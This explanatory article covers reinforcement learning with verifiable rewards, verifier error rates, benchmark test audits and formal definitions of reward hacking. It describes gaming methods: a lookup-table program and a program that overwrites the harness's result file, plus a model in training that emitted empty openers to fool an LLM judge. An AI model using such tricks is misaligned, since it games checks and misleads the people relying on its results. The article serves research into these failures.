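# Unit tests, answer checkers and other verifiable rewards as proxies for correctness

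## What are the proxy and the true reward when a program checks the answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions with a number called the reward, then adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network fitted to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Some tasks can be scored more simply, by a short program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key or runs generated code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly released family of language models, gave training on such checks its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program, or sometimes the model, that accepts or rejects a response is called the verifier.

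Developers want this training to produce correct responses, but they reward the responses that the checker accepts. These are mostly the same responses, which is why the method works. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model purely on rule-based rewards, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a program written by the model can pass every test and still be wrong on an input that no test contains. Acceptance is therefore a proxy for correctness, used because a machine usually can't compute correctness itself.

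Early users of the method were confident in the proxy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, DeepSeek-AI said it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but performance on the task doesn't improve. It also described the results of test cases as "objective feedback on correctness". These results are objective in that the same program will normally get the same verdict twice, but the verdict can still be wrong.

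### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of RLVR into four steps. First, the model independently produces several responses to a prompt. The verifier then gives each response a 0 or a 1. Next, normalisation converts these verdicts into scores relative to the group of responses. Finally, an update to the model's parameters makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The update changes the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training requires no worked solutions, only verdicts on the model's own attempts.

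The usual method for the normalisation is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the update can favour responses that beat the prediction. Instead of training this network, GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* applied the formula to scores from a learned reward model, with 64 responses to each question. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the formula but used rule-based rewards and sampled 16 responses. By August 2025, most RLVR systems used GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula, with a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise.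 RLVR does not require GRPO, and *Tulu 3* used PPO instead.

If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 responses in a group, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The formula then gives each accepted response a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one response, that response scores about +3.87. If it accepts all of them or none, every reward equals the mean and the verdicts contribute nothing to the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, and mentions a 2025 proposal to leave the division out.

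When only one response to a hard prompt is accepted, training pushes the model very strongly toward that response. The push is equally strong whether the response solved the problem or the verifier accepted it by mistake, because no term in the formula depends on correctness. The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither helps identify which accepted responses are right.

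### Four kinds of response

The distinction needs two symbols. For a prompt x and a response y, let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. R is the proxy reward and c the true reward. Averaging each over the prompts, and over the responses that the policy gives to them, yields two numbers between 0 and 1:

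J_R = E[R(x, y)], the probability that the verifier accepts a response

J_C = E[c(x, y)], the probability that a response is correct

This notation is close to that of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). Training pushes J_R up. If some change to the policy raises J_R and lowers J_C, the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' (2022) definition.

Since R and c each take two values, every response belongs to one of four groups. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and someone who knows the truth sorts them (the counts are invented):

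| | Accepted (R = 1) | Rejected (R = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (c = 1) | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong (c = 0) | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Here J_R is 0.44 and J_C is 0.40. The verifier judged 920 responses correctly, accepting 380 correct ones and rejecting 540 wrong ones. It also rejected 20 correct responses and accepted 60 wrong ones. Moya and colleagues call the 60 accepted errors "hacks". Their definition doesn't require a motive, although the word suggests one, so an honest mistake that no test catches counts just as much as a deliberate trick.

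Three ratios with different denominators describe the verifier's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, here 60 of 600, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, 20 of 400, or 5%. Only the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, describes what the training reinforces. Here it is 60 of 440, or about 14%.

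The hacked share can be far higher than the false-positive rate because it also depends on how often the model answers correctly. If both error rates stay the same but the prompts are harder, so that only 40 of the model's 1,000 responses are correct, the verifier accepts 38 correct responses and 96 wrong ones. The hacked share is then 72%, even though the verifier still rejects 90% of wrong answers.

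Published figures do not always use the expected denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. This is a share of the rejected responses, not a false-negative rate, which would be a share of the correct ones. The matching number in the table is 20 of 560, or 3.6%.

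The two error rates and the two averages fit together in one line of accounting:

J_R = (1 − false-negative rate) × J_C + false-positive rate × (1 − J_C)

With the numbers in the table, J_R = 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.44. The gap between J_R and J_C is a poor measure of the verifier's errors. It is 4 percentage points in the table, although 6% of all responses are accepted errors, because the 20 wrongly rejected responses cancel part of the excess. Moya and colleagues assume for their analysis that the verifier never rejects a correct response, in which case J_R − J_C is exactly the probability of an accepted error.

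Both error rates depend on the responses the model writes, although people quote them as properties of the verifier alone. The false-positive rate, for example, is an average over the wrong responses the model happens to write. If training shifts the model from mistakes that the tests catch to mistakes that they miss, the rate goes up even if the verifier stays the same. Cai and colleagues treat the rates as constants in their basic model, but acknowledge that in real systems a verifier's errors can depend on the content of the response.

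### What can stand for correctness

So far we have assumed that c comes from someone who knows the truth. In practice, every source available to a researcher can be wrong.

One source for what counts as correct is the written specification. In HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 hand-written Python tasks, the specification is a short English description at the head of each function. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that these descriptions are often too vague to determine what a program should do. A description may omit, for instance, whether inputs can be negative or how the function should handle an exceptional case. The researchers added explicit input conditions, written as code, to 83 of the tasks. These conditions make it possible to judge correctness, but partly by settling questions the original author had left open.

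A reference solution, the program that a task's authors regard as correct, is more definite. A checker can run it alongside the candidate program and compare the outputs. But reference solutions can have bugs too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11% of its problems. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but it lacked a pair of brackets, so Python grouped the conditions incorrectly and the function rejected 31 December 1999. A program that handles this date correctly would therefore be marked wrong when compared with the reference.

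Researchers can also judge correctness with a larger test suite that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ this way, raising the average number of tests per task from under 10 to 764. Passing all the tests remains a common working definition of correctness, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) adopts it. This definition is attractive because a machine can apply it to any number of programs. But the larger suite is still just another verifier, with a lower false-positive rate. It also depends on a reference solution. The expected outputs in HumanEval+ come from reference programs, so Liu and colleagues first had to rewrite the originals.

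All of these stand in for the intention of the person who set the task, which is arguably what everyone ultimately cares about. It is also the hardest to check against, because the person may have written it down badly or may never have thought about the case on which two programs differ.

In mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* rewards the final answer and places no constraint on the reasoning before it. A response can therefore earn the reward when two mistakes cancel and produce the right number. This response is correct if c means "the final answer is right", but it is an accepted error if c means "the argument is valid". The choice between these definitions depends on what the developer wants the model for, and improving the answer checker will not settle it.

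"True reward" therefore depends on the choice of c. Once c is fixed, the number of responses in each cell of the table is a matter of fact, so the true reward is not arbitrary. But two hacked shares are comparable only if they were measured with the same c.

### Three wrong programs with full marks

For example, the task might be to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The test suite has three tests, all on lists of odd length: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [9, 1, 4, 7, 3] should give 4.

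Program A sorts the list and returns the element at position n/2, rounded down, where n is the length of the list and positions count from zero. For an odd length, this is the median. For [1, 3, 5, 7], the program returns 5, but the median under the usual convention is 4, the mean of the two middle values. Liu and colleagues found this sort of ordinary bug in real output. ChatGPT had written a function to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which does not preserve order. The function passed all of HumanEval's original tests for the task.

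Program B contains a table with the three tested lists and their answers. It looks up its input in the table and returns 0 for anything else.

Program C tampers with the recorded verdict instead of computing a median or passing the tests as they stand. For example, it might overwrite the file where the harness (the code and environment that run the tests) stores the result.

All three programs have R = 1 and c = 0. Put them in a group of 16 with one correct program and 12 that the verifier rejects, and GRPO gives A, B, C and the correct program the same score, +1.73. Three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to accepted errors. The programs differ in what it would take to catch them:

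| | Original tests | Add [8, 2, 6] → 6 | Add [1, 3, 5, 7] → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Program A | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Program B | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Program C | accepted | accepted | accepted |

B fails any new test unless its author extends the table. A passes every further test on lists of odd length but fails on [1, 3, 5, 7], which has an even length. C passes any added test because its recorded verdict no longer depends on the tests.

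The choice of c matters even in this small case. Python's *statistics* module has a function `median`, which averages the two middle values of an even-length list, and a function `median_high`, which returns the larger of them. Program A computes the high median. If the person wanted that, A is correct and the program that averages is the accepted error. From here on, "the median" means what Python's `median` returns for non-empty lists of numbers, so A is wrong. B and C are wrong under either definition.

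## Do tests and answer checkers err in only one direction?

A test is valid if every correct program passes it. Suppose every test in a suite is valid and deterministic, so that the same program always gets the same verdict. A correct program then passes them all, and the suite accepts it. Whenever c = 1, R = 1 as well, so for every prompt and response

c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y)

Such a suite may accept a wrong program, but it never rejects a correct one.

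Averaging both sides gives J_C ≤ J_R for every policy, so the acceptance rate is an upper limit on the true success rate. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, valid tests would also have accepted the 20 correct responses that the verifier rejected. J_R would then be 0.46 instead of 0.44, and it would exceed J_C by 6 percentage points because 60 of the 1,000 responses were incorrect but accepted.

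The inequality also makes it safe to add valid tests. A program has to pass the whole suite, so a new test can't add to the set of accepted programs. If the test is valid, every program it removes is wrong. Adding [1, 3, 5, 7] → 4 to the median suite removed Program A and kept the correct program. For a fixed policy that sometimes answers correctly, the hacked share therefore can't rise. This argument doesn't cover further training on the larger suite.

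All of this depends on validity, which depends on c. In the median-finding task, c covers only non-empty lists. Python's own `median` raises an error on an empty list, so it would fail a test that passes in an empty list and expects 0. One such test among hundreds is enough to break the inequality, so that J_R can fall below J_C.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues in 12 open-source Python projects, provides many examples. The model gets an issue and the project's code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the developers' fix, without breaking tests that already passed. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail them.

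In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks with flawed tests or descriptions. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited 138 of these, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged. The audit found material flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention.

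One task is to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A solution that uses another name fails at the import, before any test checks its behaviour. Another task comes from the algebra library SymPy, whose developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often failed even though they had fixed the described bug correctly.

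Tests like these can also reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the project's release notes.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose from the benchmark's 500. A strong model kept failing these problems, so they are the most likely to have tests that reject correct work. About 82 of them are flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 problems have no flaws. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass.

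OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and in July 2026 it published an audit of that too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. A review in which AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the true number could be higher.

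A single benchmark can err in both directions, and some of these tasks accept incomplete fixes rather than reject correct ones. For tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests" as the problem. The agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

OpenAI conducted both audits and has an interest in the result, because it can blame broken tasks for its models' failures. But it had also built SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, and it withdrew its support for both. Some evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that a revised version, SWE-bench Pro V2, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. That total does not separate tests that were too strict from tests that were too weak.

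Running tests on the reference solution is a simple way to check for invalid ones. If a correct reference fails, something is wrong with the tests or the harness. Rajan excluded one of the first 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because its reference patch failed in the harness. When a language model wrote extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference patch, so most were invalid and unsafe to add. A test that passes this check can still be invalid. The developers' patch for pylint passes the test that imports `get_annotation` because the patch defines a function with that name.

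Even a test that checks for the right behaviour may be unreliable. OpenAI noted that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously, depending on the operating system or Python version. Small failure rates add up over a suite. If each of 20 tests independently fails a correct program 1% of the time, the suite rejects that program about 18% of the time. A time limit may also cause a correct but slow program to fail, which is a verifier error unless the task requires speed.

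### Matching an answer to a key

A rule-based answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its format and compares it with a key. It usually errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Cai and colleagues give the example of 12/36 when the key has 1/3. If the key is right and the rules equate only expressions that are equal, every accepted answer is correct. The inequality is then reversed, with R ≤ c and so J_R ≤ J_C.

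In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on mathematics problems, with GPT-4o judging which responses were correct. Over 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but the responses came from a strong model, and the share would probably have been lower with a weaker one. The matchers also rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and about 22% on one harder dataset. They rejected more correct answers as the models writing them became stronger.

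The figure of over 38% that Cai and colleagues cite comes from *TinyV*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025). They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a rule-based matcher had rejected even though the answer was in the required format. Two language models regraded these and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

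The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly describes this as a share of all the model's responses. The false-negative rate was probably much lower. If the matcher accepted nearly all of the roughly 800,000 other responses, it wrongly rejected about 10% of the correct ones, which is fairly close to the 14% Huang and colleagues found.

Many wrong rejections come from trivial differences in formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two of these were settings of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Under that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Models don't produce all these variants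 equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for training. One matcher returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them. A training system that scores a missing verdict as 0 would penalise these correct answers too.

Xin also found that the same matcher made the opposite error and accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it checked when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. The other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers. A numerical tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, but it breaks R ≤ c when the answer has to be an exact integer.

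### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, but it may also accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the reference answer and one of ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the phrase "Thought process:". On average across five sets of questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted 80.6% of the empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The researchers discovered the problem when a model in training began to produce almost nothing but openers like "Thought process:".

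These false-positive rates were measured on responses chosen to fool the judge, so they aren't estimates of the rate for ordinary wrong answers. On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Close agreement on a fixed sample is evidently weak evidence of how a judge will perform on responses outside it.

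Zhao and colleagues reduced the errors in two ways. When they left the question out of the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. They also fine-tuned a smaller judge on data that included 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. This lowered its average acceptance rate to 0.1%, even though the training data did not include the ten test phrases.

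On ordinary problems, model judges both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey also describes a learned reward model that erred mostly the other way, rejecting 39.2% of correct responses and accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones. So you can't tell which error rate will be higher just from knowing that the verifier is a model.

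Some developers send only the matcher's rejections to a model judge. A response passes if either one accepts it, so adding the judge can only enlarge the accepted set, whereas adding a test can only shrink it. In the evaluation by Huang and colleagues, this arrangement recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct responses and kept the hacked share below 2%. The recovered responses were less reliable than the rest. About a fifth of the matcher's rejections that one 7-billion-parameter judge would have accepted were wrong.

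### When a right answer is not enough

Whether a right answer with invalid reasoning counts as an accepted error depends on c, as Gupta and Joshi also point out. The choice of c can also change the direction of a verifier's errors. Suppose a matcher recognises right answers perfectly, and c requires both a right answer and a valid argument for it. Every response with c = 1 then has R = 1, but some accepted responses have c = 0, so the matcher errs only by accepting, as a suite of valid tests does. If 50 of the 380 accepted correct responses in the earlier table had used an invalid argument, the stricter c would raise the hacked share from 14% to 25% without changing any verdict.

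| Verifier | Direction of error | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Suite of valid, deterministic tests | Accepts wrong programs only | Every correct program passes every test, every time |
| Tests written for one developer's fix | Both | How closely the tests match the task description, and how much of it they cover |
| Rule-based matcher, c = right answer | Mostly rejects correct answers | The key is right, and the rules and tolerances equate only equal answers |
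| Perfect answer matcher, c = right answer and valid reasoning | Accepts invalid reasoning only | The matcher recognises every right answer |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Often accepts wrong responses, but also rejects correct ones | The judge, its prompt and the responses it sees |
| Matcher followed by a model judge | Both, with fewer rejections and more acceptances than the matcher alone | How accurate the judge is on the responses that the matcher rejects |
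| Proof checker | Rejects correct programs that come without a proof it can check | The formal statement expresses the intended task, and the checker is sound |

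## Is an incomplete test suite a hackable reward?

When every test is valid, J_C can't exceed J_R. Training pushes J_R up, but this bound doesn't determine whether J_C rises or falls. Correctness may rise along with acceptance, or it may fall while accepted errors rise by more. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal condition for when a proxy reward allows such a fall.

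Their definition compares policies in pairs. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_C(π) > J_C(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a switch that lowers J_C but leaves J_R unchanged doesn't count. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left the training algorithm out of the definition because researchers can't reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

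One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan. To increase its reward, the robot has to clean at least one more rewarded room, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, so the owner is no worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

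The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose its plan at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that chooses with equal probability between cleaning only the attic and doing nothing earns 0.5 from the proxy on average but is worth only 0.5 to the owner. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available as well as on the two rewards.

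### Three programs and a policy that mixes them

Language models choose their responses at random, so mixtures are the natural case to start with. Take the median task and a policy that picks one of three programs: a correct one, Program A (which passes the tests but fails on lists of even length), and one that the tests reject. Suppose training changes their probabilities like this:

| | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | J_R | J_C |
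|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The acceptance rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while correctness falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the test suite is a hackable proxy for correctness.

Much smaller shifts in probability can also raise J_R while lowering J_C. J_R is 1 minus the probability of the rejected program, and J_C is the probability of the correct one. So J_R rises and J_C falls exactly when the rejected and correct programs both lose probability to the accepted error, Program A. This can happen with any policy that sometimes writes each of those two programs. For example, moving one percentage point from each to Program A raises J_R by one point and lowers J_C by one point.

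Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem includes both.

The theorem holds because the expected rewards J_R and J_C are linear in the policy's probabilities. Each is the sum of every response's probability times its reward. With three responses, every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give one particular response. Policies with equal J_R lie on a line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The same is true of J_C. If the J_R lines and the J_C lines run in different directions, they cross at every point inside the triangle, and next to each crossing is a wedge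 of policies with higher J_R and lower J_C. The lines avoid this wedge only if they run in the same direction and both rewards increase toward the same side, which makes the rewards equivalent. A trivial reward has no such lines, because it gives every policy the same value.

In tasks with several steps, expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in every possible direction, so the same argument applies to these tasks.

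The theorem implies that a suite of valid tests for one prompt is unhackable in only three cases. Either the suite accepts no wrong response, so R and c are the same, or the prompt has no correct response, so J_C is always 0, or the suite accepts every response, so J_R is always 1. A suite of the last kind is useless for training, but it is unhackable because no change of policy can raise its reward.

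Equivalent rewards don't have to be identical. Suppose a verifier made mistakes at random, accepting any wrong response 10% of the time and rejecting any correct one 5% of the time. Then J_R = 0.10 + 0.85 × J_C for every policy, so the two averages always rise and fall together. An incomplete test suite instead accepts Program A every time and rejects some other wrong programs every time, so training can favour the wrong programs that pass.

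### When the set of policies is smaller

With one prompt and valid tests, an incomplete suite is unhackable over deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt. Hacking would require a switch between responses that raises J_R and lowers J_C, so it would have to go from a rejected response to an accepted one and from a correct response to a wrong one. The first response would then be both correct and rejected, which valid tests rule out. Switching from the correct program to Program A lowers J_C to 0 but leaves J_R at 1, so the two policies are not a hackable pair.

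This result depends on the tests being valid. In the pylint task that OpenAI audited, the tests reject correct solutions that don't use the function name `get_annotation`. If the tests also accept some wrong solution, replacing a rejected correct solution with that wrong one raises R from 0 to 1 and lowers c from 1 to 0.

It also depends on there being only one prompt. Suppose a policy answers one of two equally weighted prompts correctly and gives a rejected answer to the other. Both J_R and J_C are 0.5. A policy that gives accepted errors to both prompts has J_R = 1 and J_C = 0, so the suite is hackable even though both policies are deterministic. Averaging over prompts has the same effect as mixing responses. The same thing can happen in a larger training set if the two policies give the same answers to all the other prompts, so two prompts with weak tests can be enough to make the suite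 hackable, however good the tests are on the rest.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every reward is unhackable with respect to some other reward that is non-trivial and not equivalent to it. This doesn't guarantee that a given test suite is unhackable with respect to correctness, as the example with two prompts shows.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem remains even among only policies that already score well, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain small regions in which all the probabilities can vary freely. In the median task, moving from (0.95, 0, 0.05) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), in the same order as before, raises J_R from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers J_C from 0.95 to 0.01. Each policy passes the tests at least 95% of the time and writes a single program at least 95% of the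 time.

The theorem doesn't quite cover real language models. A network with a few billion parameters can't set the probability of every possible thousand-token response independently, so its possible policies form a much thinner set than all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite but thin sets, and only one allows a non-trivial unhackable pair. To show that the reward is hackable for a particular model, one would need to find two settings of its parameters where the second has higher J_R and lower J_C than the first. Two checkpoints from a training run can supply such a pair, and Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens.

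### Is the test suite a simplified version of correctness?

A test suite might seem to be a simplification of correctness that leaves out some of the details. Skalse and colleagues define simplification precisely. One reward is a simplification of another if it treats as equal some policies that the other ranks differently, but never reverses a ranking and never separates policies that the other treats as equal.

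Consider the three kinds of response in the median task, with deterministic policies and one prompt. The last column adds the two rewards together:

| Response | R | c | R + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accepted error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the one setting where the test suite is unhackable, its reward R is not a simplification of correctness c, because R adds a distinction that c doesn't make. Program A and the rejected program are equally wrong, but R gives Program A 1 and the rejected program 0. Nor is c a simplification of R, because c distinguishes the correct program from Program A, while R gives both 1.

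R and c are both simplifications of R + c, which ranks the correct program first, Program A second and the rejected program last. R ranks the top two equally, and c ranks the bottom two equally. Skalse and colleagues note that two simplifications of the same reward are never hackable relative to each other, which gives another explanation of the result for one prompt. With two prompts or with stochastic policies, the suite is hackable, so R and c can't both be simplifications of the same ranking.

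### A definition that starts from a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) thought the condition for unhackability was too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones, since hardly any realistic proxy could meet it. They also wanted to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, for example, but few people would call that reward hacking. They also wanted a threshold, so that a mediocre result wouldn't count as reward hacking.

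The definition relies on a reference policy, which represents either the behaviour the designer had in mind or the model before training. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with at least one policy that maximizes it.

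In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the researchers trained a policy on average speed alone, its cars blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In all five environments they tested, including a language model trained on a learned reward model, optimizing a correlated proxy led to a worse result than the reference policy.

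For a one-sided verifier, we can work out the correlation exactly. Suppose that under the reference policy a fraction g of responses are correct and a fraction a are accepted, with g and a strictly between 0 and 1. Since c and R are always 0 or 1, their variances are g(1 − g) and a(1 − a). Every correct response is accepted, so the product c × R is the same as c and its average is g. The covariance is therefore g − ga, or g(1 − a). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

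r = g(1 − a) / √(g(1 − g) × a(1 − a)) = √(g(1 − a) / (a(1 − g)))

If g = 0.30 and a = 0.36, then r = √(0.192 / 0.252), or about 0.87.

The formula also has a simple reading in terms of the verifier's errors. The ratio g/a is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and (1 − a)/(1 − g) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier rejects. So

r = √((1 − hacked share) × (1 − false-positive rate))

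In the example, the hacked share is about 17% and the false-positive rate about 9%. If the prompts were hard enough that only 2% of responses were correct, the same false-positive rate would give a hacked share of 81% and a correlation of only 0.42. The correlation depends on how often the reference policy is correct, as well as on the tests.

The suite is hackable under this definition too, despite the correlation of 0.87. A policy that writes only incorrect answers that the suite accepts has J_R = 1 and J_C = 0, so it maximizes the proxy but is worse than the reference policy, whose J_C is 0.30. A policy that always answers correctly also has J_R = 1, but under this definition the worse policy determines whether the suite is hackable.

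This assumes that for every prompt, the tests accept some incorrect program. A policy that maximizes R must still answer correctly on prompts where the tests accept correct programs and reject all incorrect ones. If the tests were this good on 40% of the prompts, every maximizing policy would have J_C of at least 0.40, and the suite would not be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Two prompts with weak tests would still make it hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. For most programming tasks, though, 40% is unrealistic, because a lookup table like Program B can pass any fixed list of tests that only compare outputs, provided the table fits in the response.

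Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the traffic failure to optimization moving the policy into situations the reference policy rarely reached, where the correlation no longer held. A test suite can be hacked without such a shift. In the example above, 6% of the reference policy's responses are already incorrect but pass the tests, and training only has to make them more common.

The correlation is even less informative about responses that the reference policy never writes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) notes that the definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount on those responses. If the reference policy never writes a lookup table or any other accepted error, then r = 1, but a policy that writes only lookup tables still maximizes R with J_C = 0. Liu, Sun and Zheng respond by training against the worst true reward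 compatible with the measured correlation. Both groups also use the correlation to bound how much true reward a policy can lose if it writes only responses that the reference policy could write.

### How well the definitions fit

The two definitions can give different results for a verifier that errs only by rejecting correct answers. Suppose the key is 1/3 and a matcher rejects 12/36. A model that always writes 12/36 has J_R = 0 and J_C = 1. If it instead writes 1/3 in 60% of its answers and a wrong answer in the rest, J_R rises to 0.6 and J_C falls to 0.6. The matcher is therefore hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But if the matcher accepts at least one form of the right answer to every prompt, and no wrong answers, any policy that maximizes R is always correct, so the matcher is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

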